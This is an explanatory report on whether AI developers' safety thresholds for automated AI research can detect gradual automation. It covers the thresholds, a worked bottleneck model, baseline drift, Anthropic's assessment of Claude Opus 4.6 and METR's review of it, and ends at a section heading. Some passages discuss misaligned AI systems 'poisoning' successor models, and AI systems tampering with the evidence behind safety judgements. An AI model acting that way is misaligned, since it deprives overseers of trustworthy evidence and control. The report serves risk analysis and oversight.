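# Whether AI companies' safety thresholds can detect AI research being automated piece by piece

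## What the thresholds are for and what piecemeal automation means

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities would call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. For each danger the policy covers, the developer describes a level of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and the protections required at that level. A typical rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat.

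METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had written one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they define their thresholds.

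The companies' promises differ in strength. At its highest level, OpenAI promises to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it said in a separate statement on AI policy that the framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic used to imply that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, but it dropped that language in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. If one developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google's *Frontier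 Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends a level of security for each threshold, with the caveat that such measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

Most thresholds concern what a person could do with a model, such as making a pathogen or scaling up cyberattacks. Automated AI research hurts nobody directly, but developers track it because it could change how fast all the other dangers arrive. Anthropic tests AI research before other fields partly because the work probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess. Another reason is that automating it could, by itself, speed up AI progress until every other threat in the policy develops very quickly. In 18 of the 25 interviews with AI researchers reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D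 and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the researcher described automated AI research as amplifying other AI risks.

Part of the worry is that AI progress could outpace the safeguards against its risks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which do still better research, until years of progress fit into months or less. Not all safeguards would speed up to match. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), likewise expects the processes that create risk to speed up more than those that reduce it. If AI progress becomes twice as fast,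 a safeguard that takes a year to build arrives after two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

The other part concerns who, or what, builds the next model. When AI systems write training code, prepare data and run safety tests, a flaw or an unwanted goal in one generation can carry over into the next. Chan and colleagues write that misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from their developers' intentions) could "poison" the models that follow. Risk assessment may suffer too. Anthropic warns that by the time AI research is largely automated, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the company's own safety judgements, and a careful assessor would have to allow for the possibility that evidence had been tampered with.

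It is uncertain whether any of this will happen. Chan, Winter and their co-authors list four factors that could slow the feedback loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and large training runs take months. They judge the evidence on these factors to be mixed but think the loop could overcome them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper also led by Chan, describes possible benefits for oversight, since researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and AI systems leave fuller logs of their work than people do. A threshold commits a developer to preparing for the bad case, though nobody can yet establish the value of those preparations.

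### AI research as a chain of tasks

Developing a model involves at least six kinds of work: choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running and debugging it, analysing results, and deciding what to scale. Suppose a researcher chooses to study whether a model learns mathematics better when the easy problems come first. She then decides what to compare and collects or generates the data. Somebody writes the code, runs it across many machines, watches for failures and fixes them. The results need interpreting, because a small improvement may be noise. Finally, the laboratory has to decide whether to use the finding in its next large training run, where a mistake costs far more than in the trial.

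In piecemeal automation, AI takes over such tasks one after another, and no single model or date marks the point at which a researcher is replaced. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Research judgement has progressed differently. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Debugging remains patchy, at least at OpenAI, whose GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

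By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from about 1% early in the year, and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves.

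So the researchers are still there, but their jobs have changed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues expect people to move towards checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. This complicates any threshold that refers to "a researcher", because a researcher's job changes as AI takes over parts of it.

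In interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025, 17 of the 25 researchers described some version of a gradual path in which AI first speeds up everyone's work, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles. One scientist at a leading AI company thought the change was "much more gradual" than the "all or nothing" view implies, in which self-improving AI does not exist until one day somebody gets it working.

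### Substitution tests and acceleration tests

Developers define their thresholds using two kinds of test. Under a substitution test, a model reaches the threshold when AI can do the whole job of a researcher, a team or a research staff. Under an acceleration test, it reaches the threshold when AI progress speeds up by a stated or described amount. All three developers use both tests. A model can reach Anthropic's single threshold, or the upper of OpenAI's two levels, by meeting either test, while Google DeepMind has a separate level for each. OpenAI's lower level, which it sets at the value of a good assistant for every researcher, doesn't fit neatly under either test.

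The two tests require different evidence. A developer can try to settle a substitution test in advance by giving a new model research tasks and comparing its work with that of experts. But it is hard to find tasks that represent the job. Chan and colleagues note in the measurement paper that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, whereas real research involves vague objectives, long projects and coordination with other people. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

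An acceleration test requires a baseline rate of past progress and a way to tell what caused any speed-up, but it does not have to define what a researcher does. Some of the evidence also comes late, because progress has to speed up before anyone can measure the change. OpenAI therefore calls its substitution route a leading indicator and its acceleration route a lagging one. Anthropic partly addresses the delay by counting speed-ups it expects as well as those it has observed.

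The word "speed-up" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to researchers' productivity or to the pace of AI progress. Doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress, which also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. Readers took an early wording of Anthropic's current threshold in both senses. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of policy changes that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities.

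### What counts as detection

A threshold has no effect until the developer formally finds that a model, or the company's own rate of progress, has reached it. This finding triggers the linked safeguards. Outsiders can rarely make it, since developers use their newest systems internally first. Detecting piecemeal automation with a threshold therefore means that the developer makes the finding, makes it early enough to build the safeguards, and makes it for the right reason.

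A threshold might never be triggered even if AI did most of a laboratory's research, because assessors could keep finding, correctly under its wording, that AI had not replaced anyone. Publishing figures on automation does not prevent this. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such figures, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that, as of October 2026, neither had proposed a value at which they would trigger any limit. A rise from 26% to 60% in the share of the work that Claude leads would have had no automatic consequence.

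A trigger can fail by coming too late, after the speed-up it should have warned of. All three developers have made some allowance for this. OpenAI describes its lower level as an earlier milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the upper level requires. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress reduces the margin. Such margins are hard to calibrate. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer defined as a sixfold scale-up. In its 2024 review of that policy, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had fallen back on observation and rough estimates. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may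 be sensible.

The condition about reasons is the least obvious. AI progress can accelerate because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, and a threshold triggered for those reasons would not be evidence of automation. A developer could also make the opposite mistake and credit new chips with a speed-up that came from AI. When the same evidence would support either finding, the verdict depends more on who makes the judgement than on the state of the research. Anthropic came close to describing this situation in February 2026. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google also expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

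Subjectivity matters more when one answer would burden the company giving it. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself cited this perverse incentive as one justification for rewriting the policy.

Tighter wording would leave less room for judgement, but one forecaster told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress it should guard against. A benchmark score is easy to verify, but a laboratory could automate most of its research without reaching the chosen score, or reach it with little effect on the pace of research. A phrase such as "dramatic acceleration" describes the danger more directly, though whoever applies it has to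 judge whether it has been met.

A test written for an end state could miss gradual automation because each new model takes over only a little more work than the last, and the test remains formally unmet while humans still do a few tasks, however much else has changed. But small gains add up to faster overall progress, which an acceleration test can detect whichever tasks the gains came from. Gradual change also gives a developer many chances to notice that the end state is near.

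## A worked example: a laboratory that automates its research one task at a time

In this example, people at first do all of a laboratory's research, and AI systems then take over their tasks one at a time. There are four stages, at which AI has automated 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of research labour time. The numbers are illustrative, and help show when a test such as Anthropic's current one, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, would detect the change.

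"Labour time" means the time each task took before AI. If writing and debugging code once filled half of everyone's working week, AI that does all of it has automated 50% of labour time. At 90%, AI also designs routine experiments, monitors them and analyses the results, while people choose the questions and decide which findings to use in large training runs. At 99%, people do little beyond approving the most expensive runs, and at 100% they have no research tasks left.

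### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI does each automated task ten times as fast as people used to. At the first stage, a project that once took 100 hours of labour takes 55: people still need 50 hours for their half, and AI needs five for the other. The laboratory therefore works 100/55, or about 1.8, times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the automated share of labour time and s is the speed-up on that share. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With s at 10, the formula gives about 5.3 at 90%, 9.2 at 99% and exactly 10 at 100%.

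The tasks that people still do limit how much AI can speed up the laboratory. At 50% automation, even infinitely fast AI could only double the laboratory's speed, because the human half would still take 50 hours. At 90%, human tasks account for 10 of the 19 hours that the project now takes. A visitor would still find the researchers busy with tasks AI cannot do, although AI had taken over nine-tenths of their old work.

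An earlier staff survey at Anthropic provides a rough real example. Employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. According to the formula, the assisted tasks must have gone about 2.25 times as fast, and speeding up those same tasks further could never have made staff more than 2.5 times as productive as they were without Claude. The formula fits this case only loosely, because using Claude for a task is not the same as automating it. Also, 27% of the assisted work was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, whereas the formula compares the same work before and after.

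The share of code that AI writes is also not a good measure of f. Ryan Greenblatt, in a 2025 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code.

### From faster labour to faster progress

Progress speeds up less than labour grows because new ideas need testing, and a test that occupies a thousand chips for a week still takes a week even if AI wrote the code in an hour. With more labour and the same chips, the laboratory has to run smaller experiments or choose among its ideas more carefully. The example therefore assumes that the pace of efficiency gains (how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result) rises with the square root of labour, so four times the labour doubles the pace.

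Progress comes from larger training runs as well as from efficiency, and Anthropic combines the two in an example in its policy. In a normal year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so "effective compute", their product, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by 81. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year, or three times the old rate in logarithms. Under the square-root assumption, the laboratory needs nine times its old labour.

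| Labour time automated | Labour speed-up | Pace of efficiency gains | Efficiency gain in a year | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3× | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.4× | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 12× | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 3.0 | 28× | 2.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 3.2 | 32× | 2.1 |

The laboratory does not meet a doubling test until AI has automated about 99% of the work. At 90%, it already makes eight years' normal progress in five years, and most of its staff have changed jobs. The total is lower than the figure in the efficiency column because half of normal progress comes from growth in compute, which automation does not affect in this example. When the last person stops doing research, the total rises only from 2.0 to 2.1, so an acceleration test would barely detect the change.

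The argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, as METR (2026) pointed out in its review.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 99% is fragile. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Total progress at 90% | Total progress at 99% | Share automated when progress doubles |
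|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.0 | 99% |
| AI does its tasks instantly | 2.1 | 5.5 | 89% |
| AI is 5 times as fast as people | 1.4 | 1.6 | Never |
| Pace rises with labour to the power 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 88% |
| Pace rises with labour to the power 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Never |
| Compute for experiments grows in step with labour | 3.1 | 5.1 | 74% |

"Never" means that the laboratory could automate everything without doubling its progress. In that case only a substitution test could detect what had happened.

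In reality, the automated share and the speed of AI would probably rise together. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do and yields more AI research from each unit of compute. A laboratory at 90% automation might therefore have much faster AI than it had at 50%, and would reach the doubling earlier than the first row implies.

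The range of powers from 0.3 to 0.7 comes from Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026. His best guess is that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45. He also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms, while the example of the imaginary laboratory assumes half. On his numbers, progress doubles when labour speeds up about 5.3 times, which the laboratory reaches at 90% automation. He understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require a speed-up of about eight times for the same doubling, which the laboratory reaches at 97%.

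Anthropic's estimate seems to be far higher. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a productivity gain of about four times, based on a staff survey, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Greenblatt is very sceptical that this could mean a fortyfold speed-up of labour, which he thinks would far more than double progress. He concedes that the survey may mostly have measured impressions, in which case the fortyfold figure has no clear meaning. But if Anthropic does believe that doubling progress takes a fortyfold speed-up of labour, the imaginary laboratory could not meet the test at any level of automation, because its AI is only ten times as fast as people.

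### Whether compute and labour can replace each other

How far extra labour can make up for scarce chips is disputed. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and the square root sets it at exactly 1 as a compromise. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and researchers with more time to think can get by with fewer experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute.

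Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards it. In their first model, which counts raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.

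The second model counts how many experiments near the size of the largest AI models a company can afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because those AI models kept growing, yet wages made up a shrinking share of spending. Under this model, the companies could not replace experiments with people, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

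If labour and compute start with equal weight in the imaginary laboratory, an elasticity of 2.58 brings the doubling forward to about 92%. With an elasticity of zero, total progress never rises above the baseline rate, however much labour AI supplies. At 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of efficiency gains, which would limit total progress to 1.5 times the baseline rate.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it implies that the number of frontier experiments companies could run never changed. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and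 a different method lowered it to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

Whether compute becomes a bottleneck depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a result from a run a thousandth of the size carries over reliably, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But human researchers already extrapolate from small runs, so in Whitfill and Wu's model that skill changes the outlook only if AI becomes better at it than people are. Chan and colleagues leave open whether compute is a bottleneck for much the same reason. Greenblatt leans towards an elasticity near 1, at least while labour and compute grow less than thirtyfold.

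Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for running AI researchers, compute for training new models, and data as possible bottlenecks. A laboratory that replaces staff with AI systems needs chips to run them, possibly the same chips that its experiments need.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check this finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

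A company can also avoid a compute bottleneck by buying more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that when AI speeds up researchers, their employer has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He calculates that counting this growth lowers AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to under 50%. The last row of the table above likewise combines the effects of automation and extra compute. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, the laboratory doubles its progress at 74% automation, but the extra compute accounts for half of the growth in research effort, measured in logarithms.

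### What eight times as much code implies

The same kind of reasoning can also run in reverse, from a real laboratory's output to how much faster its researchers have become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

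Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate "researcher uplift", the factor by which people would have to speed up in everything they do to match the benefit of AI. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old, that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. The simplest standard model then gives an uplift of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with this result.

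Kwa found that the uplift hardly depends on whether more code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and discussion. This is because the amount of code depends on both the speed of coding and the time people spend on it. If code is of little use without other work, researchers move time from coding to other research. To produce eight times the code in the few hours left, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast, and the uplift is about 2.75. If code is a good replacement for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding and need only about a fourfold speed-up to produce the same amount of code. The uplift is then about 3.1.

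When Kwa lets AI help less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is 2.5. He notes that it could also be too low, because the simple model would give 3.2 if AI made other research tasks just 1.3 times as fast.

Kwa's argument also casts doubt on the bottleneck formula, which assumes that every unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If that were strictly true and coding took up half of researchers' time, code output could at most double. So if the eightfold rise is real, researchers must be using some of the extra code, and the formula underestimates the gains from partial automation. Under Kwa's simple model, the imaginary laboratory would work 3.2 times as fast at 50%, compared with 1.8 under the formula, and would double its progress at about 95%.

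But the extra code may be worth less than the old code. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to eight times probably has other causes.

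Researchers may also write code that contributes little. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build web interfaces and diagrams that they would never have made by hand. His model assumes that people divide their time in the way that most benefits research, but they may code more because it has become fun. They can also misjudge how much AI helps. Developers in the 2025 experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. If the speed-up were concentrated among staff who do no research, Anthropic's research would gain less than the average implies.

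Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa relied too heavily on a single metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen by a factor of only about 2.5 and Kwa's argument fails. The simple model would then give an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could help settle it by checking a sample of its code and publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

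Even Kwa's higher estimate would not meet a doubling test. He uses Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress to calculate that an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and that a doubling requires an uplift of about 3.5. He thinks an uplift that large would require AI to have automated more than 90% of coding. His requirement is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3 because he leaves out the part of progress that comes from larger training runs.

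Kwa still finds the situation alarming, partly because extra compute speeds up research without counting towards a doubling caused by AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, research would be about five times as fast by the time the company met the test.

### Baseline drift

All these calculations compare a laboratory with itself before automation. Evaluators often compare a new model with the previous one instead, and a large change can then go unnoticed because the baseline moves with each model. This problem is called baseline drift. Suppose twelve successive models double the imaginary laboratory's rate of progress in equal percentage steps. Each model makes progress only about 6% faster than the last, so an assessor who asks whether each one has dramatically accelerated research will correctly answer no twelve times.

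Small steps are easy to dismiss even without a formal comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in a February 2026 podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. He said the earlier figure "doesn't register". A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the passage. By his estimates, the pace of work rose by only about 10–14% over those six months.

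*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot that compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5. METR randomly assigned participants to one of the models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on such a task, the total speed-up with Fable 5 would be 3.6-fold, twice the measured figure.

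A fixed baseline prevents the drift. Anthropic's current policy compares progress with the fastest rate the company has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions to research. Mowshowitz reports that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline period in its assessment of Anthropic. Amodei estimates that AI gave a speed-up of about 5% towards the end of that period, which should distort the baseline only slightly.

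A fixed baseline becomes less useful as a comparison over time because everything else about the laboratory changes too, including its staff, chips and research questions. Nobody can run the 2024 laboratory alongside the 2026 one to see the difference. Even measuring individual researchers with and without AI has become hard. Kwa recounts that METR wanted to repeat its 2025 experiment with newer models, but that developers were too attached to AI for a randomised trial to be possible.

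## Anthropic's earlier threshold: replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic used a substitution test from the end of March 2025 until late February 2026, when a new policy made a doubling of AI progress the threshold. During that time, the company had to decide whether AI could replace a junior researcher while AI was already taking over parts of the job.

### The two levels

A model would reach Anthropic's lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic would then have to meet the ASL-3 security standard, meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. It would also have to write an "affirmative case" in which it identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

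Anthropic defined the upper level, AI R&D-5, as "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold annual growth in the compute used to train frontier models between 2018 and 2024, a factor of 2.8 from better algorithms, and a factor of 3 from improvements made after training. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such progress in one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35). The factor of 3 was an informal guess, and because it enters the calculation twice, a true value of 2 would have lowered the threshold to about 550-fold. At this level Anthropic wanted, at a minimum, security strong enough to keep out state-level attackers.

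The numbering of the thresholds implies that AI will replace a junior researcher first and speed up the whole field later. If research is automated piece by piece, the order could be reversed, because AI that does most of each researcher's work might speed up progress before it can do any one researcher's entire job.

Under the policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had reached it. The company therefore had to decide whether it could still rule out AI R&D-4.

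### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while the old policy was still in force. A team called Takeoff Intel assessed the model's research abilities, and a second team criticised the assessment. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided that the model had not reached AI R&D-4. In the *System Card* (2026) released with the model, Anthropic conceded that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

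Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests, so they were no longer much help in judging whether it had reached the threshold. Anthropic had designed them to show that a model was still below it. Each task was easier than the whole job, so a model that failed could not be ready for the job, but a model that passed might not be ready either.

| Task | Level to reach (estimated expert time) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
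|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small piece of performance-critical code | 300× (40 hours) | 427× with experimental tools, 190× with standard ones |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× (4–8 hours) | 34× |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | Score of 12 (4 hours) | 21–22 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 66% |
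| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Carry out scaled-down versions of Anthropic research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Anthropic concluded that these tests were saturated or nearly so, and planned to stop using them. The kernel result was especially worrying because the same model did more than twice as well with a better "scaffold" (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), which suggested that ordinary testing had missed some of its capability. The scores were also inconsistent with one another as measures of how capable the model was. On a set of software problems that Anthropic used for an earlier, easier checkpoint, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45, slightly below the required half.

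The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two believed the model could already do the job. Several of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and said that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

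Anthropic had not decided beforehand what result would count as reaching the threshold, though it expected a model at AI R&D-4 to get many positive answers across most or all areas of the company. It included people in infrastructure and maintenance in the sample because heavy users of Claude might have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people who seldom use a model have less basis for judging it.

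The same staff estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half of them believed it had at least doubled their output. Such estimates are unreliable and may well be too high. But even if they were all correct, AI R&D-4 would still have been unmet, because it requires AI to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, not just make researchers more productive.

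Staff thought the model fell below the threshold because it lacked judgement and persistence. Some said it could finish a week of entry-level work in less than a day if a person guided it. On its own, it could not complete a week-long task with the usual ambiguities. It also had a poor grasp of the organisation's priorities, lacked taste in finding simple solutions, and struggled to change its plans when new information came in. A separate review of how staff used the model identified many real research tasks that it had failed and that a new human recruit would have found straightforward.

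Anthropic described its position as a "gray zone" and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It had also made the verdict matter less by committing to both safeguards that AI R&D-4 called for, whatever the staff answered. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, and when Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report, to the standard of an affirmative case, for every frontier model more capable than that one. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold unnoticed, little harm would have followed, but only because Anthropic no longer relied on the threshold to trigger these safeguards.

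In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process for making such decisions had broken down. He was alarmed that a staff survey had replaced tests. He added that every other company's process was worse.

### METR's review

Anthropic soon relied on the survey for a larger claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy. The report considered whether AI could automate research in any field where very fast progress would be dangerous, such as cyberwarfare or AI itself. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not yet match an entry-level researcher, except perhaps on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, and so was far from automating research as a whole. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low.

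METR examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and some unpublished evidence. It also had the right to veto publication, but it let METR publish the review without redactions. METR hopes to remove this veto from future reviews.

METR's main objection concerned partial automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed all the results, while people only decided the overall direction, research would not be fully automated. Yet progress could become much faster and bring the dangers that Anthropic described. By the bottleneck formula, if setting the direction used to take a tenth of researchers' time, research labour could speed up almost tenfold while people still set the direction.

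The objection applies most clearly to the risk report's broad claim about automating research as a whole. It is less clear that AI R&D-4 would have missed METR's scenario. Junior researchers mostly carry out research that others have planned, so AI that did all of that work might have reached the threshold. That depends on how much judgement a junior researcher's job requires. Anthropic's staff evidently thought it requires a lot, since they counted the model's weak grasp of priorities and trouble with ambiguity against it. On that reading, AI could have taken over nearly all the execution without reaching the threshold.

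METR also thought the survey could not support Anthropic's confidence that the risk was "very low". The lowest answer available on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague would have chosen the same answer as one who saw no chance. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with a risk just under 50%.

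The survey's wording may also have swayed respondents. Its title referred to the safety level at issue, its opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the table containing the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it noted that people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. It also doubted that staff could judge the limits of a model they had barely used, because developers in its own 2025 experiment had badly misjudged how AI affected their work.

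Of the five people Anthropic contacted again, one never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a second conversation, and one did not answer the question.

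Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely for reasons outside Anthropic's report. The public had been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's own evaluations supported the same conclusion. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the model has a "time horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. That is well short of the week-long assignments that staff had described as its weak point. Some of the unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped persuade METR. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, or at least demanded much more information.

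Months of uneventful public use can show that a model was safe to release, but a company has no such evidence when it first uses a new model for its own research, which is when the threshold is supposed to give warning.

METR recommended that future surveys let people give any percentage, or at least include an option such as "below 1%", and that Anthropic survey more people, using more neutral wording. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which might reveal an acceleration earlier. Anthropic's known response concerned details. METR expected the company to correct the account of the missing answer and to state that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. It did not expect a revision that would address its objection about partial automation, which remained in the updated review. By then Anthropic had replaced AI R&D-4,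 though its risk report still relied on the comparison with a junior researcher.

### Why a whole-job test is slow to trigger

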